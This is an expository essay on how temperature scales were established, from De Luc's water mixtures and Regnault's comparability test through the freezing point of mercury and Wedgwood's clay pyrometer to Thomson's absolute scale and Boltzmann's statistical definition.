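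Sherry (2011), in *Thermoscopes, thermometers, and the foundations of measurement*, argues that temperature became a quantity because of Black's work. Before Black, in his view, there was no way to distinguish a thermometer, which registers how much hotter one thing is than another, from a thermoscope, which registers only that it is hotter. People had been putting numbers on their instruments for more than a century, but those numbers could have shown only the order from colder to hotter. Black's distinction might have changed this because, if warming the same pound of water by one degree always takes the same amount of heat, then "equal degrees" means something about the water and not only about marks on a tube.

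Black's example gave equal degrees a meaning but did not test whether any thermometer had them. He took for granted that equal volumes of water at 100 and 150 degrees reach 125 when mixed, which is true only if the degrees are already evenly spaced and water needs the same heat for each one. Sherry's thesis is therefore most convincing as a claim about when it became possible to ask whether a thermometer was evenly spaced. It took others almost another century to find an answer that most physicists would accept.

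### De Luc's mixtures

De Luc tested thermometers with mixtures of water. If equal weights of water at freezing and at boiling exchange heat only with each other, the mixture's temperature should be exactly halfway between the two, which is 40 on De Luc's 80-degree scale. In general, if a fraction w of the water starts at boiling and the rest at freezing, the mixture should be at 80w degrees, so three parts of boiling water to one of freezing water should give 60. A thermometer with evenly spaced degrees would show the calculated temperature for every mixture.

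None of De Luc's thermometers did, but some came much closer than others. These are their readings at a calculated temperature of 40, with the equivalents on a scale of 100 degrees:

| Liquid | De Luc's scale | Scale of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated temperature | 40.0 | 50.0 |
| Mercury | 38.6 | 48.3 |
| Olive oil | 37.8 | 47.3 |
| Camomile oil | 37.2 | 46.5 |
| Thyme oil | 37.0 | 46.3 |
| Saturated salt water | 34.9 | 43.6 |
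| Alcohol | 33.7 | 42.1 |
| Water | 19.2 | 24.0 |

De Luc wrote of mercury that "certainly nature gave us this mineral" for making thermometers. Even by his own test, however, mercury was imperfect. Five degrees of calculated heat moved it by 4.6 degrees just above freezing and 5.3 degrees just below boiling.

De Luc's calculation replaced an assumption about how mercury expands with the assumption that the specific heat of water, the heat needed to warm a given weight of it by one degree, is the same at every temperature. In 1808 the English chemist John Dalton objected in *New System of Chemical Philosophy* that nobody had established this, and that until someone did, mixing hot and cold water to find the true midpoint was "of little use". Nobody could establish it by heating water and watching a thermometer, because they would first need to know that the thermometer's degrees were equal.

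Dalton also had a reason to think the assumption false. Like most of his contemporaries, he believed heat was a fluid, called caloric, which flowed between bodies. When boiling and freezing water mix, the mixture takes up about one-ninetieth less space than the two did separately. Dalton thought this shrinkage must squeeze out caloric and make the mixture hotter than the true midpoint. The midpoint between freezing and boiling is 122 degrees Fahrenheit, and De Luc's mixture had brought a mercury thermometer to about 119. De Luc concluded that the mercury read three degrees too low. Dalton, who thought the mixture was too hot, guessed that mercury would read only about 110 at the true midpoint.

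The French mineralogist René-Just Haüy also reasoned from caloric, but came to the opposite conclusion. According to NYU, he thought that some of the caloric entering a body expands it instead of raising its temperature, and that cold water needs more caloric for this expansion than hot water does. De Luc's mixtures would then be cooler than he had calculated. So one experiment gave three different temperatures for the same water, depending on which theory of heat people used to interpret it.

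We can calculate how much the specific heat of water would have to vary for each thermometer's reading to be correct. When equal amounts of hot and cold water are mixed, the cold water gains the heat that the hot water loses. If the mixture's true temperature is t on the scale of 100, the cold water has warmed by t degrees and the hot water has cooled by 100 − t. For mercury's 48.3 to be correct, the colder water would have to take about 7 per cent more heat per degree than the hotter water. For alcohol's 42.1 it would have to take about 38 per cent more, and for the water thermometer's 24.0 more than three times as much. De Luc's experiment gives a fairly good reason to distrust the water thermometer, but a much weaker one to prefer mercury to olive oil.

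Two errors could also cancel out. Adair Crawford, a physician who had defended the mercury thermometer with similar experiments, conceded that as the temperature rose, water might need more heat per degree and mercury might expand more per degree. A mercury thermometer could then show the expected midpoint "so as to deceive us", in Dalton's paraphrase, even though neither substance behaved evenly. Dalton believed this had partly happened to Crawford.

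### Dalton's scale and the appeal to gases

Dalton spaced the degrees differently. He supposed that every pure liquid expands in proportion to the square of its temperature above the point where it freezes or is densest. Water nearly follows this rule on an ordinary mercury scale, and Dalton renumbered the scale so that mercury would follow it too. The freezing point of mercury moved from −40°F to −175°F, and about 110°F on the old scale became 122°, the midpoint between the freezing and boiling points of water.

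His main argument for the new scale was that it made other laws simple. He reported that on this scale the pressure of steam and the volume of air each grow by a constant factor for equal rises in temperature, and that a hot body loses the same proportion of its excess temperature in equal times. He thought the "union of so many analogies" was almost sufficient to establish the scale.

The laws do not fit together as well as he believed. If air expands by the same factor for each equal rise, then at the true midpoint its volume must be the geometric mean of its volumes at freezing and boiling. Dalton's figure for the whole expansion was 37.6 per cent. The air would therefore have expanded by

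$$\sqrt{1.376} - 1 \approx 17.3 \text{ per cent}$$

at the midpoint, which is 46 per cent of the whole. Because air and mercury thermometers nearly agree between freezing and boiling, a mercury thermometer would then read about 115°F, not the 110°F that his rule for liquids requires. A scale that makes one law exact can spoil another, and Dalton had no principle for deciding which laws mattered more.

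Other physicists hoped that gases would expand evenly. In 1802 Dalton and Gay-Lussac both found that different gases expand by the same fraction of their volume for the same rise in temperature. One explanation was that gas particles are too far apart to attract one another much, so only heat affects the volume. Chang responds to this argument that "Not all functions of one variable are linear!" Even if volume depends only on heat, all gases might expand unevenly in the same way.

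In 1821 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace tried to derive the even expansion of gases from the caloric theory. He took temperature, T, to be the density of the free caloric in a space. If ρ is the density of a gas and c is the free caloric in each of its molecules, his assumptions about how caloric repels caloric, and how molecules emit and absorb it, gave

$$P = K_1\rho^2c^2 \quad \text{and} \quad T = K_2\rho c^2,$$

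where P is pressure and K₁ and K₂ are constants. Dividing one equation by the other removes c, which nobody could measure, and leaves P proportional to ρT. Since density falls as volume rises, the volume of a gas at constant pressure must be proportional to its temperature. Physicists still use this relation for gases at low pressure, but they no longer believe in caloric, so Laplace's derivation is not a reason to accept it.

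### Regnault's comparability test

The French experimentalist Henri Victor Regnault used as little theory as possible. He asked whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another, a requirement called comparability, instead of trying to prove that any thermometer's degrees were evenly spaced. If two mercury thermometers give different readings in the same bath, at least one of them is wrong, and we can tell this without knowing the true temperature or what heat is.

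In results published in 1847, he compared mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass. All of them agreed at the fixed points, but above 100°C they drifted apart. The table gives the number of degrees by which each one read above or below an air thermometer:

| Air thermometer | Choisy-le-Roi crystal | Ordinary glass | Green glass | Swedish glass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
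| 150 | +0.40 | −0.20 | +0.30 | +0.15 |
| 200 | +1.25 | −0.30 | +0.80 | +0.50 |
| 250 | +3.00 | +0.05 | +1.85 | +1.44 |
| 300 | +5.72 | +1.08 | – | – |
| 350 | +10.50 | +4.00 | – | – |

At 350°C by the air thermometer, the readings of mercury thermometers made with crystal and with ordinary glass differed by 6.5 degrees. The glass expands along with the mercury, so the height of the column depends on both, and different kinds of glass expand by different amounts. Agreeing to use mercury therefore could not settle the spacing of the degrees without agreement on the glass too.

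Regnault's air thermometers kept the air at a nearly constant volume and measured its pressure. If p₀ is the pressure at 0°C, the temperature t comes from the formula

$$p = p_0(1 + \alpha t),$$

where α is a constant. To test them, he filled one with air at a pressure of about 763 millimetres of mercury at 0°C and another with thinner air at about 583 millimetres. He compared them at six temperatures between about 96°C and 340°C, and their readings never differed by more than 0.29°C. He concluded that the air thermometer was "perfectly comparable" and that he would use no other instrument above 100°C.

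A little of the air in Regnault's air thermometers sat in thin tubes outside the heated vessel, and he measured its temperature with mercury thermometers, which he had just rejected. Chang gives good reasons why this did no harm. There was so little air in the tubes that an error in its temperature hardly affected the result. The tubes were also at fairly low temperatures, where mercury and air thermometers agree closely. Most importantly, Regnault was checking whether the final readings agreed, so he did not need to show that every step towards them was beyond question.

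Comparability is necessary but not sufficient for an evenly spaced thermometer. The formula for p already assumes that equal rises in pressure mark equal rises in temperature, and comparing two air thermometers does not test that assumption. If someone renumbered every air thermometer by the rule u = t²/100, two instruments that had agreed exactly would still agree. Regnault's results ruled out mercury thermometers as a single standard, but they did not show that air expands evenly.

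The result also depends on what counts as a type. When Regnault compared an air thermometer with one that contained a different gas, the two agreed at about 98°C but differed by 1.21°C near 195°C and by 2.95°C near 320°C. So "air thermometers" passed his test, but the broader type "gas thermometers" did not. Someone defending the mercury thermometer could likewise count each kind of glass as a separate type. The air thermometer still had an advantage, because it gave almost the same readings after a large change in the density of the air, whereas the mercury thermometer needed a particular kind of glass. But Regnault's method was not guaranteed to single out one type. As NYU points out, several types might have passed the test while disagreeing with one another, or every type might have failed. Granados Mateo adds that someone could always think of another condition to vary, so deciding when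 the agreement was good enough took trained judgement.

### Whether the spacing was a choice

When a mercury thermometer reads 50 and an alcohol thermometer reads 44, an operationalist sees no disagreement to resolve. Operationalism, which the American physicist Percy Bridgman made famous, identifies a concept with the operations people use to measure it. On this view each type of thermometer defines its own standard, so there is a mercury temperature and an alcohol temperature. This avoids the spacing problem, because X is defined by Y, with no unknown law between them. But it also multiplies concepts. Mercury thermometers made of crystal and of ordinary glass would measure different quantities, which makes it hard to say why Regnault was right to count their disagreement against them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science* record that Bridgman later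 gave up the claim that operationalism is a complete theory of meaning, and that Chang defends a moderate version that does not reduce meaning to operations.

A conventionalist thinks that there is one concept of temperature but that people choose how to space its degrees. In the simplest version of this view, any instrument will do as the standard, much as any stick will do as a unit of length. Regnault's comparison of glasses shows that the choice needs more care, since a convention that gives two answers for the same bath is useless. A more sophisticated conventionalist picks the instrument that makes the laws of heat simplest, which is roughly what Dalton did. This reason for preferring one scale to another resembles Carnap's requirement that an exact concept be fruitful. But people need to know many of the laws before they can compare the scales, and they discover those laws with thermometers.

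A realist holds that temperature is an objective property and that at most one spacing is correct. De Luc was a realist in this sense when he called his calculated figures degrees of "real heat". Realists face the full spacing problem because they claim that there is a true f but cannot observe the values that would reveal it. They can, however, explain why comparability matters. Chang traces this requirement to what he calls the principle of single value, under which a real property cannot have two different values in the same situation. He thinks neither logic nor experience can prove this principle, but that people cannot accept something as real if it violates it.

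Regnault's results do not favor either the realist or the sophisticated conventionalist, since both would reject an instrument that gives several values for one temperature. They would disagree about the 2.95-degree difference between the readings from air and the other gas. A realist would say that at least one of the two gases gave the wrong temperature and that physicists still had to find out which. Regnault had no independent standard for settling this, though *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer* reports that his air thermometers later turned out to agree in practice with the absolute scale that William Thomson derived from thermodynamics.

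## Carrying the scale past the reach of touch and mercury

A mercury thermometer works only while its mercury is liquid, from about −38°F to 675°F. Touch fails well before either limit, because very cold and very hot things injure the skin. To measure the cold of a Siberian winter or the heat of a pottery kiln, people had to extend the concept of temperature to conditions where neither touch nor mercury worked. Moral theorists make a similar extension when they apply judgements about a few people to enormous numbers of people.

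### Gmelin's frozen thermometer

In January 1735 the naturalist Johann Georg Gmelin, exploring Siberia for the Russian government, recorded −120°F at Yeniseisk. Birds fell from the air as if dead, and smoke would not rise from the chimneys. Gmelin wrote that his thermometer, "not subject to the same deception as the senses", left no doubt about the cold.

The thermometer was wrong because its mercury had started to freeze, as the physician Charles Blagden explained in 1783 in *History of the Congelation of Quicksilver*. Mercury shrinks as it solidifies, so the column fell much further than the cold alone would have made it fall. The air was probably only a few degrees below −39°F.

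Gmelin missed two signs that mercury can freeze. In the winter of 1736–37 a colleague wrote to him that the mercury in his barometer had frozen. On his way to look, Gmelin noticed that the cold felt milder than on other days, and he blamed the freezing on water left in the mercury after cleaning. Once dried, he said, the same mercury stayed liquid on days that were much colder by the thermometer. But the thermometer also contained mercury, so it could not show how cold those days were if mercury froze. The following winter, his thermometer stood at −46°F for two days, then at −108°F, and half an hour later at −19°F. Blagden attributed the −108°F reading to a thread of mercury that had frozen fast in the tube and slipped down when it thawed, which would mean that the lowest reading came when the weather was getting warmer.

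Others found Gmelin's figures credible. Jungnickel and McCormmach (2016), in *Mercury*, quote William Watson, who thought them "scarce to be doubted" because Gmelin had taken great care and his assistants had obtained similar readings elsewhere in Siberia. Comparability, the agreement between instruments of one type that Regnault later required, could not reveal the error, because every mercury thermometer fails in the same way when its mercury freezes.

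### Where mercury freezes

In December 1759 Joseph Adam Braun, a professor in St Petersburg, put a mercury thermometer into a mixture of nitric acid and snow, and the reading fell to −352°F. When he took the thermometer out, the mercury did not move for more than twelve minutes. Later that month he broke the bulb of another thermometer and found a solid, shining metal that flattened under a pestle. Braun knew that mercury contracted when it froze, but he did not allow for this in his readings, and he put the freezing point hundreds of degrees below zero.

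Joseph Black and Henry Cavendish independently worked out how to avoid this mistake. A liquid stays at one temperature while it freezes. A thermometer surrounded by freezing mercury should therefore stop at the freezing point, and its own mercury should stay liquid as long as some of the mercury around it does. Thomas Hutchins, the governor of Albany Fort on Hudson's Bay, tried this in December 1781 with apparatus that Cavendish had designed. He put two mercury thermometers into a mixture of snow and nitric acid, one of them bare and the other with its bulb inside a small cylinder of mercury. Hutchins, in *Experiments for Ascertaining the Point of Mercurial Congelation*, recorded these readings, among others:

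| Time | Bare thermometer | Thermometer surrounded by mercury |
|---|---|---|
| 9:31:00 | −60°F | −40°F |
| 9:33:29 | −150°F | −40°F |
| 9:37:07 | −300°F | −40°F |
| 9:41:19 | −400°F | −40°F |
| 9:45:00 | −448°F | −40°F |

The mercury in the cylinder had frozen. Alcohol thermometers, which do not freeze at such temperatures, showed that the mixture had never been colder than about −46°F. In *Observations on Mr. Hutchins's Experiments for Determining the Degree of Cold*, Cavendish concluded that freezing had shrunk the mercury in the bare thermometer as much as about 400 degrees of cooling would have, or roughly 3.5 per cent of its volume. When the instruments came back to London, he found that their maker had misplaced the boiling point, and he corrected the −40 reading to about −39.

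Some of the trials went wrong because mercury can stay liquid a few degrees below its freezing point. In one, the mercury inside the thermometer froze first, and the reading dropped to −79°F while the mercury around it was still liquid. A similar accident probably misled Guthrie, a physician in St Petersburg, who thought he had shown that mercury was still liquid at −305°F. But when Hutchins kept a thermometer in visibly melting mercury for more than an hour, the reading stayed at −40°F or −41°F.

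These experiments showed that Gmelin's and Braun's extreme readings came from the contraction of mercury, but they were less conclusive about its exact freezing point. As Granados Mateo points out, Cavendish had to assume, without proof, that mercury kept contracting regularly until it froze. The alcohol thermometers read only about −30°F in the same freezing mercury. De Luc had argued that mercury, unlike alcohol, contracts evenly down to its freezing point, but his experiments used mixtures of liquid water and so could not test this below the freezing point of water.

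The French physicist Claude Pouillet found better evidence in 1837. He used a very cold paste of solid carbon dioxide and ether to compare an air thermometer with a thermocouple, a junction of two metals that produces an electric current when heated or cooled. The two agreed down to the temperature of the paste. According to NYU, the thermocouple showed mercury freezing at −40.5°C, and six alcohol thermometers read within half a degree of that. Hutchins's alcohol thermometers had probably disagreed with mercury because their maker had based the degree spacing on alcohol's expansion between 32°F and 122°F, which is greater per degree than its expansion in the cold.

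Chang calls Pouillet's result "quite an impressive consistent ring of measurement methods". The volume of air, the volume of alcohol and the current in a thermocouple depend on different physical processes, so it would be surprising if all three departed from even spacing in the same way. But Pouillet's instruments agreed with one another more closely than they agreed with the modern value for mercury's freezing point, about −38.9°C. Cavendish's corrected figure, about −39.3°C, was closer to it.

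### Wedgwood's clay and silver

At the highest temperatures, people could judge heat only by the colour of the fire. In *An Attempt to Make a Thermometer for Measuring the Higher Degrees* (1782), the English potter Josiah Wedgwood complained that terms like "red heat" and "white heat" were far too vague. Copper and cast iron both melted at what some people called a white heat, though cast iron needed a far hotter fire.

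Wedgwood measured the heat with clay, which shrinks permanently when fired, and more so in a hotter fire. He made small pieces exactly half an inch wide, fired them, let them cool and slid them along a channel that narrowed from 0.5 to 0.3 inches. The further a piece went, the hotter the fire had been. He divided the channel into 240 degrees, with zero at a red heat fully visible in daylight. On this scale silver melted at 28 degrees and cast iron at 130.

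A potter could use these degrees to repeat a firing, but could not convert them to Fahrenheit. Two years later, in *An Attempt to Compare and Connect the Thermometer for Strong Fire*, Wedgwood wrote that his thermometer stood "in a detached state", because the clay began to shrink only at heats too great for mercury. He needed something that responded to both ranges, so he chose a piece of silver, which expands when heated. He measured the expansion in another narrowing channel, made of a material that expands very little, and set the channel's zero at 50°F.

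He first compared the silver with the Fahrenheit scale. Heating it from 50°F to the boiling point of water, 212°F, moved it 8 divisions along the channel, or 20¼°F for each division. Heating it to the boiling point of mercury, which he took to be 600°F, moved it 27½ divisions, or 20°F for each. He then heated the silver and some clay pieces together in a large oven. At a low red heat the silver stood at 66 divisions and the clay at 2¼ degrees. In a stronger fire they stood at 92 and 6¼. Counting 20°F for each division of silver, the two Fahrenheit temperatures were

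$$50 + 66 \times 20 = 1370 \quad \text{and} \quad 50 + 92 \times 20 = 1890.$$

Four clay degrees therefore covered 520°F, which makes each one 130°F, and the zero of the clay scale came out at about 1,077°F. The melting point of silver, at 28 clay degrees, was then

$$1077 + 28 \times 130 = 4717°\text{F}.$$

The modern value is about 1,763°F.

Chaldecott's *Josiah Wedgwood (1730-95)* identifies several causes of the error. Clay does not shrink evenly in the range where Wedgwood compared it with silver, and silver expands more per degree when it is hotter. Clay also keeps shrinking while it stays in the fire, so the pieces responded to time as well as temperature, although Wedgwood's tests had convinced him that a few minutes were enough. He also used the wrong boiling point for mercury. With the correct figure of about 675°F, each division of silver would have been worth nearly 23°F in the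 second comparison, against 20¼°F in the first, so the close agreement that had reassured him was accidental.

The silver in his own experiment was still solid in the stronger fire, so the oven must have been below silver's melting point of 1,763°F, not at 1,890°F as he calculated. His conversion was based on two readings only four clay degrees apart, yet he extended it to fires as hot as 160 clay degrees, which he put at 21,877°F.

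Even without the conversion, the clay scale was unreliable. Wedgwood reported that copper melted at 27 degrees, just below silver, although copper melts more than 200°F above silver. His own best trial had put copper at 32 or 33, but he published a figure he obtained with help from an expert at the London Mint. Pieces of the same type also did not always agree with one another. By 1798 other users were finding that silver melted at 22 degrees on the pieces Wedgwood sold, probably because he had made them from a different batch of clay.

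As an independent check, Wedgwood tried to measure the heat of his clay pieces by how much ice they melted, a method that Lavoisier and Laplace had just developed in France. His results were useless because some of the water froze again before he could collect it. Chaldecott argues that nobody at the time could have shown what was wrong with his calibration.

### Rivals that agreed with each other

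Other investigators later obtained much lower melting points for silver. Chaldecott collected their results, including these:

| Year | Investigator | Method | Silver melts at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1782 | Wedgwood | Shrinking clay | 4,717°F |
| 1810 | Guyton | Wedgwood's clay, rescaled with a platinum instrument | 1,893°F |
| 1821 | Daniell | Expansion of platinum | 2,233°F |
| 1827 | Prinsep | Alloys tested with an air thermometer | 1,830°F |
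| 1830 | Daniell | Expansion of platinum, improved design | 1,873°F |
| 1836 | Pouillet | Thermocouple calibrated with an air thermometer | 1,832°F |
| 1879 | Violle | Measuring the heat in a hot body | 1,749°F |

Chang says that the standards Wedgwood's critics favoured were each "as poorly established as Wedgwood's own". The platinum instruments worked only if platinum kept expanding evenly at high temperatures. Investigators who measured the heat in a hot body usually assumed that each degree of cooling released the same amount of heat. Those who used air assumed that it expanded evenly, and Regnault's later tests of air thermometers still went no higher than about 340°C (644°F). Chang thinks the main strength of these methods was that they agreed with one another.

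This agreement was rough, and some of it is weak evidence. Estimates of the melting point of zinc ranged from 648°F to 932°F. Prinsep's and Pouillet's values for the melting point of silver differed by only 2°F, but both men relied on air thermometers, so an error in the assumed expansion of air could have affected both results. Guyton's platinum instrument probably did not work above about 600°C, far below the melting point of silver, so his good result for silver involved some luck.

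Even so, the results count heavily against Wedgwood. If silver melted at 4,717°F, the methods based on platinum, air and measured heat would all have given less than half the true figure, each for a different reason. It is much more likely that Wedgwood's method was wrong. Gmelin's thermometers also agreed with one another, but they all depended on liquid mercury.

Trusting platinum because it agrees with air, and air because it agrees with platinum, is still somewhat circular. Chang accepts this and says he is describing how people develop concepts and knowledge, not giving a strict justification. He borrows the philosopher Otto Neurath's comparison of people trying to improve their knowledge to sailors rebuilding a ship at sea. They can never take it into dry dock, so they have to stand on some planks while they replace others. Wedgwood's scale had no other method to support it, whereas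 his rivals had several methods that at least agreed with one another.

### Whether a new instrument makes a new concept

On the operationalist view Percy Bridgman set out in 1927, shrinking clay and expanding mercury define two different concepts, so it is a mistake to ask whether Wedgwood got the temperature of melting silver wrong. Bridgman's own example was length. We can measure the distance to a goal post with a ruler, but not the distance to a star, so he held that a star's distance in light years is a different kind of thing from a distance of 100 metres. He thought that, strictly, each set of operations should have its own name.

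This is a useful warning against assuming that a familiar word means the same thing everywhere. But performing the same operation does not guarantee the same meaning either. Gmelin read his thermometer in Siberia exactly as he would have in St Petersburg, but below −39°F the reading no longer measured the cold.

Chang replies to Bridgman by pointing out that Wedgwood wanted to connect his scale to Fahrenheit's. People already believed that a kiln had a temperature in the same sense as a room, so a new instrument had something to get right even before anyone could measure temperature there. They also had rough ideas about temperature's causes and effects. For example, they expected a fire that melts cast iron to be hotter than one that cannot. Wedgwood's scale fit this expectation, since cast iron melted at 130 degrees and a smith's forge, which could not melt it, reached only 125. For Chang,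 the meaning of a concept depends on all the ways people use it, and measurement is only one of them.

He gives two requirements for extending a measured concept. The first, conformity, is that the new standard should agree with any meaning the concept already has in the new region. The second, overlap, is that the old and new standards should give consistent results where both work. Conformity gives a reason to doubt Wedgwood's figures for copper and silver, since anyone who heated both metals in one furnace could see which melted first. It is almost no help in deciding whether silver melts at 1,763°F or 4,717°F, because people's rough ideas about kilns were only about which fire was hotter.

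### Ways of extending a scale

Wedgwood's first scale was not connected to the mercury scale. This is the most cautious way to extend a concept, because it requires no assumption about how the new degrees relate to the old ones. But without a connection, the old scale cannot be used to check the new one, and the new degrees may not be regularly spaced.

A joining instrument, like Wedgwood's silver, overlaps with the old standard at one end and the new one at the other, but it also has to behave regularly in between. Wedgwood measured how silver expanded up to the boiling point of mercury and assumed it kept expanding at the same rate in a red-hot oven. He made a similar assumption about the clay. Chang compares the result to "a bridge made of three twisted planks held together with a few nails".

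Chang calls another method leapfrogging. Investigators establish a law in the ordinary range, such as how much platinum expands per degree, and assume that it holds beyond that range. This avoids joining several scales, and Daniell's platinum instruments show that it can work fairly well. But measurements in the ordinary range cannot show where the law stops holding. Mercury, for example, contracts regularly over hundreds of degrees of cooling, then suddenly shrinks at its freezing point by as much as it would over several hundred more degrees.

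No single substance is suitable for measuring temperature over the whole range, so scales based on different substances have to be joined. Alcohol stays liquid in extreme cold but agrees poorly with mercury and air at ordinary temperatures, and even platinum melts if it gets hot enough.

The most ambitious method is theoretical unification. A theory of heat could explain why a gas, a metal and a thermocouple all respond to the same quantity, and predict how each will depart from even spacing. Investigators could then correct each instrument separately and would have a reason to expect the corrected readings to agree. But the theory would also need evidence, and much of it would have to come from measurements made with the instruments the theory was meant to correct.

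## Defining temperature by theory, and the cases theory leaves unsettled

In the 1840s physicists still measured temperature by how a particular substance behaved, and they preferred air mainly because air thermometers agreed with one another. William Thomson, the Glasgow physicist who later became Lord Kelvin, wanted a definition that did not depend on any substance. He based one on a theory of heat engines that the French engineer Sadi Carnot had published in 1824.

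### Carnot's engine and Thomson's two scales

A heat engine takes in heat from a hot body, gives out heat to a cold one, and does work. Carnot imagined a simple one, made of gas in a cylinder with a piston. The gas draws heat from the hot body and expands, pushing the piston out. With the cylinder then insulated, the gas keeps expanding until it cools to the temperature of the cold body. Next, the piston moves partway back, compressing the gas while the cold body absorbs heat from it. With the cylinder insulated again, the piston moves the rest of the way back, which warms the gas to its starting temperature. The gas does more work as it expands than it takes to compress it. If there is no friction and no heat leaks, the engine is reversible, meaning that it can also run backwards and use work to carry heat from the cold body to the hot one.

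Carnot's main result was that all reversible engines working between the same two temperatures get the same work from the same heat, whether they contain air, steam or anything else. *Do we know what the temperature is?* quotes him as saying that the work is "independent of the agents set at work to realize it". If one reversible engine got more work from the same heat than another, it could drive the other backwards. The second engine would return all the heat to the hot body, and some work would be left over. Carnot assumed that heat passes through an engine undiminished, like water through a mill, and physicists gave up this idea around 1850. They kept his result because a pair of unequal engines would still move heat from cold to hot without outside work, which nobody has ever seen happen.

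In 1848 Thomson used this result to define a scale on which "all degrees have the same value". A unit of heat that falls by one degree through a reversible engine yields the same work anywhere on the scale. He could not build such an engine, so he calculated the work from measurements of the pressure of steam and the heat needed to produce steam.

By 1854 he had accepted James Joule's view that an engine turns part of its heat into work, and he proposed a second definition. If a reversible engine takes in heat $Q_1$ at temperature $T_1$ and gives out heat $Q_2$ at temperature $T_2$, then

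$$\frac{T_1}{T_2} = \frac{Q_1}{Q_2}.$$

For example, an engine that takes in 373 units of heat from steam and gives out 273 to melting ice turns the other 100 into work. The temperatures of the steam and the ice are then in the ratio 373 to 273.

NYU gives figures for both scales, from which this table follows. The 1854 temperatures are in degrees above freezing.

| Air thermometer | 1848 scale | 1854 scale |
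|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 22.2 | 20.0 |
| 50 | 53.3 | 50.0 |
| 80 | 82.0 | 80.0 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 150 | 141.9 | 150.1 |
| 200 | 180.4 | 200.2 |

The two scales put bodies in the same order but space them differently. Apart from errors in Thomson's data, a temperature θ on the 1848 scale is a logarithm of the temperature T on the 1854 scale:

$$\theta = 100 \times \frac{\ln(T/273.15)}{\ln(373.15/273.15)}.$$

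Each degree down the 1848 scale therefore lowers T by the same fraction, about 0.3 per cent. At −100 on that scale T is about 200 kelvins, and at −1,000 it is still about 12. Repeated reductions by the same fraction never bring T to zero, so absolute zero lies infinitely far down the scale.

Thomson's definition no longer depended on any substance, but it still allowed two scales. They agreed on which of two bodies was hotter but not on how much hotter, much as two exact theories of value can agree on which outcomes are better but not on how much better. He chose between them partly for convenience. Joule had conjectured a simple relation between the work an engine yields per degree and the reading of an air thermometer, counted from the point where the air would have zero pressure. Thomson found that this was very nearly true and made it exact by definition, so the new scale almost matched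 the thermometers people already used. It also made the laws of gases and engines simple.

This choice affects whether we can say how many times hotter one thing is than another. On the 1854 scale, water at 20°C is 3.5 per cent hotter than water at 10°C. On the 1848 scale it is about 11 degrees hotter, but a percentage makes no sense because the scale has no lowest point. Both scales imply that a reversible engine working between these two temperatures would take in 3.5 per cent more heat than it gave out.

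### Connecting the definition to real gases

No real engine is perfectly reversible, so nobody can measure temperature directly by either of Thomson's definitions. To apply the second, he and Joule used gases. If an ideal gas expands at a constant temperature and turns all the heat it absorbs into work, a thermometer filled with it shows Thomson's temperature exactly. Joule and Thomson tested how closely real gases behave like this by forcing them through a narrow opening. An ideal gas would come out at the same temperature, but most real gases cooled slightly.

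From the amount of cooling, they calculated how far an air thermometer departs from the 1854 scale. They had set the two to agree at the freezing and boiling points of water. The thermometer reads 0.04 of a degree too high at 40 degrees above freezing, 0.18 too low at 200, and 0.41 too low at 300. Thomson's definition also helped with the disagreement between gases that Regnault could not settle, because physicists could now correct each gas separately.

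The corrections were circular, because Joule and Thomson needed ordinary thermometers to work out what was wrong with ordinary thermometers. In 1887 the British physicist Hugh Callendar showed how to deal with this. He wrote the law for a real gas as

$$pv = (1 - \varphi)RT,$$

where p is pressure, v is volume, R is a constant, and φ is a small fraction that measures how far the gas departs from an ideal one. For air, he estimated

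$$\varphi = 0.001173 \times \frac{p}{p_0}\left(\frac{T_0}{T}\right)^3,$$

where $p_0$ is normal atmospheric pressure and $T_0$ is the temperature of melting ice. To calculate φ he needed T, which was the quantity he wanted to find. So he began with the uncorrected reading of the air thermometer, calculated φ, and used it to correct the reading. He could then calculate φ again from the corrected reading, and so on.

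The repetition works because φ is so small that the rough starting temperature has almost no effect on the final one. At normal pressure and 300°C, φ is about 0.00013. If the first estimate is wrong by 0.41 of a degree, the resulting error in φ changes the corrected temperature by less than 0.0002 of a degree, and the next round changes it by far less.

Shrinking corrections show that the calculation settles on a temperature, but it would settle on a wrong one if Callendar's formula for φ were wrong. A better test is whether different gases, each with its own corrections, give the same temperature. NYU stresses that physicists have to show this agreement for all gas thermometers, since absolute temperature is supposed to be independent of the substance. They also have to check that the corrections stay small. Chua (2023) reports in *T Falls Apart* that even at 1,000°C, an air thermometer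 departs from the ideal by only about 0.6 degrees at constant volume and 1.2 degrees at constant pressure.

Chang thinks that "the 'real' values only come into being as a result of a successful operationalization", that is, once people have connected the abstract definition to actual instruments. So he does not think these corrections approach a value that existed all along. A realist could reply that the gases agree because they all respond to one property. Either way, physicists had good reason to trust the corrected readings more than the uncorrected ones.

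### Temperature as motion and as a count of arrangements

Thomson's definition does not depend on what heat is. Kinetic theory, which explains heat as the motion of molecules, led to a different definition. In 1820 John Herapath proposed that the temperature of a gas is proportional to the speed of its molecules, and in 1843 John Waterston proposed that it is proportional to their mass times the square of their speed. For a single gas, these proposals give the same order but different spacing. If someone set Herapath's scale to 0 at freezing and 100 at boiling, it would read about 51.9 at 50°C. Physicists adopted Waterston's version, which matches Thomson's scale. In modern form, the average kinetic energy of a molecule moving about in a gas is

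$$\tfrac{1}{2}m\langle v^2 \rangle = \tfrac{3}{2}kT,$$

where m is its mass, v its speed and k a number called the Boltzmann constant.

Baldovin, Iubini and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Mechanics of Systems with Negative Temperature*, write that temperature corresponds to average kinetic energy only in a special, though very important, class of cases, so the common claim that the two are the same is wrong. Nuclei in a magnetic field, for example, fall outside this class because they can exchange energy by changing the direction they point, without moving anywhere.

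The more general definition comes from the Austrian physicist Ludwig Boltzmann's account of entropy. Let W be the number of ways in which the particles of a body can share its total energy E. The entropy S of the body, and its temperature T, are then

$$S = k \log W \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{1}{T} = \frac{dS}{dE}.$$

By this definition, a body is cold if a little extra energy greatly increases the number of possible arrangements, and hot if the same energy increases it only slightly. This explains why heat flows from hot to cold. If one joule passes from a body at 400 kelvins to one at 300, the first loses 1/400 of a unit of entropy and the second gains 1/300. Total entropy rises, so the two bodies together have far more possible arrangements than before and are overwhelmingly likely to end up in one of the new ones. The flow stops when dS/dE is the same for both.

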